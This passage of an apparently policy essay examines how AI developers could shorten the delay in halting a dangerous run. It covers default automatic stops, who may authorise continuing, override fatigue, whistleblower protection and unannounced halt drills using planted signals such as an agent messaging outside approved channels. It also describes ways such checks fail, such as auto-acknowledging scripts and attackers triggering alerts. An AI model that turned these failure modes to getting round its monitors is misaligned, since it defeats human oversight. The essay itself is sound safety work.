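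A closer comparison is a hospital trial by Loeb and colleagues (2008) of 692 patients with urinary catheters, which can cause infection if left in too long. Half received usual care. For the other half, nurses had written orders to remove the catheter unless a listed reason for keeping it applied. These patients spent about 1.7 fewer days with a catheter they did not need. Staff had to reinsert a catheter in 8.6% of them, compared with 7.0% of those under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

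The orders shortened the delay without causing many needless removals, although the two groups had similar rates of infection. The trial also gave nurses the authority to act without asking a doctor, so it cannot separate the effect of the default from the effect of that authority, but an AI developer would probably want both.

Only a decision that the system may continue should cancel the automatic stop. If a reply such as "looking into it" also cancels it, staff can acknowledge an alert within a minute and then mill for five hours with the system running. Permission to continue should itself expire, perhaps after an hour.

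When OpenAI settles who may make each decision, as it has promised, it could make halting easier than continuing.

| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Anyone on call, or the timer | Speed matters most, and a pause is easy to reverse |
| Continue despite an alert | The person on call and somebody from another team | A tired or busy person should not dismiss a serious alert alone |
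| Isolate the system | The security lead or a deputy | A careless shutdown could destroy evidence or leave a copy running |
| Restart | Somebody outside the team that ran the work | The team may want its results too much |

### Where a default halt fails

Overriding alerts can become a habit. Suppose 8 of every 100 alerts are real and staff click "continue" on 90 of the 100 without reading them. On average, about seven of the eight dangerous runs will continue. Requiring a short written reason should make people look at each alert, and managers could count overrides each month to check whether staff are still looking. If nearly every halt proves needless, the developer should correct the trigger instead of blaming the staff.

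A default halt can also fail if something other than an attentive person can prevent it. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, in Australia, had a heart attack. The inquiry found that the weight of the driver's legs had probably held down a pedal whose release should have stopped the train. The train derailed, and seven people died. Likewise, a script that automatically acknowledges alerts could keep a dangerous test running while everyone is asleep. The timer should require a response that only an attentive person can give, such as a reason that refers to the particular alert.

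Stopping can itself be dangerous. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered many traffic lights that were not working. The company said that the cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some of the cars, which stopped by default while waiting, added to the traffic jams.

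The nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices warned in 2000 that automatic stop orders could end treatment that a patient still needed. An automatic halt could similarly cut off customers who depend on an AI service. An attacker might also trigger a halt by setting off alerts or disabling the system that pages staff.

The default response when nobody answers should therefore depend on what would happen if the system stopped. An internal hacking test can stop completely. A customer service assistant can return to an earlier version or pass conversations to human staff. An agent halfway through moving a company's files may need to finish copying the current file, give up its passwords and leave a record for a person to check. A hospital's system may need a second on-call team and a simpler substitute instead of a timer that switches it off.

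### Protecting people who raise the alarm

People need to believe that they will not suffer for giving a reasonable but mistaken warning. The practitioner quoted by SHRM thought authority to stop work must come with immunity from all negative repercussions. Complete immunity might be too broad, because it would also cover someone who halts a system out of malice, but a developer could protect anyone who halts one in good faith.

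In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company called this a response to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

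The public evidence does not show which account is right. Rules that protect sensitive information have a legitimate purpose, but a company could also use them to punish critics. Nobody has reported that the three were dismissed for ordering a halt, but the effect on other employees depends partly on what they believe happened. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, some staff may now wait for stronger evidence before raising a concern, which would lengthen halt delay.

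California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for safety risks who report dangers, if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An ambiguous warning might not meet that standard. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. A developer could close this gap by stating in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator and who decides when that is unclear.

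Aviation offers a model for reporting smaller problems. In 1976 the US aviation regulator arranged for NASA to receive confidential safety reports from pilots and others, because people would be more willing to report to an agency that could not punish them. The regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The system has since received about two million reports. AI developers could report near misses to a similar body, though there are so few developers that it would be harder to keep a reporter's identity secret.

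### Practising a halt

Drills, especially unannounced ones, show how long people take to respond. In the 1990s Guylène Proulx timed drills in four Canadian apartment buildings. Residents took about three minutes on average to start leaving in two buildings, and eight to ten minutes in the other two, where many could not hear the alarm well. Shields and Boyce (2000) studied unannounced evacuations of four British department stores and found that customers started to leave after about half a minute on average, often because staff told them to. Shoppers are also awake and dressed, so trained staff explain only part of the difference.

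A drill teaches people only what they practise. About two-thirds of the World Trade Center's occupants had taken part in a fire drill in the year before the 2001 attacks, but around half had never used the stairs there. Similarly, an AI developer might hold a meeting in which everyone agrees that they would stop the model, but nobody practises shutting it down. Staff might then discover in an emergency that nobody can find all the copies.

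Other industries practise with planted problems. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers must design services that survive failures. OpenAI has said it is adding automatic probes that regularly test whether its security controls work. A halt drill would also test whether people respond.

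A developer could run one as follows.

1. Two or three people plant a harmless signal, such as a scripted agent leaving a message outside an approved channel during an internal test.
2. The monitoring system sends its usual alert, and the on-call team does not know that the signal is artificial.
3. Observers record when somebody opens the alert, decides what it means, orders a halt and confirms that every copy has stopped.
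4. The team learns the truth immediately afterwards and explains what slowed it down.

The same drills could compare trigger designs. For each planted signal, a computer would randomly choose between two alerts, such as a vague instruction to escalate and a precise one with an action and a deadline. Suppose that staff halt within 30 minutes in 50% of drills with the vague alert and 80% with the precise one. The developer would need about 39 drills of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. Six teams that each had one drill a fortnight would complete all 78 in 26 weeks. The developer would need more drills if results within each team tended to be similar, or if teams that had seen the precise alert began to respond to the vague one in the same way.

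The test also needs harmless signals that look dangerous, because otherwise a team that halted for everything would score best. For each design, the developer could compare how quickly staff stop the dangerous cases with how long they needlessly stop the harmless ones. A default halt limits the delay automatically, so for that design the developer also needs to measure how often staff wrongly allow a dangerous run to continue.

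Frequent drills could teach staff to assume that every alert is artificial. The developer should keep planted signals to a small share of all alerts and require the same response to every alert. People can also mistake a drill for a real emergency. Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 began as an unannounced exercise, in which an employee heard "this is not a drill" and warned the whole state. The people running a halt drill therefore need a way to end it at once and a message ready for anyone outside the company who has heard about it.
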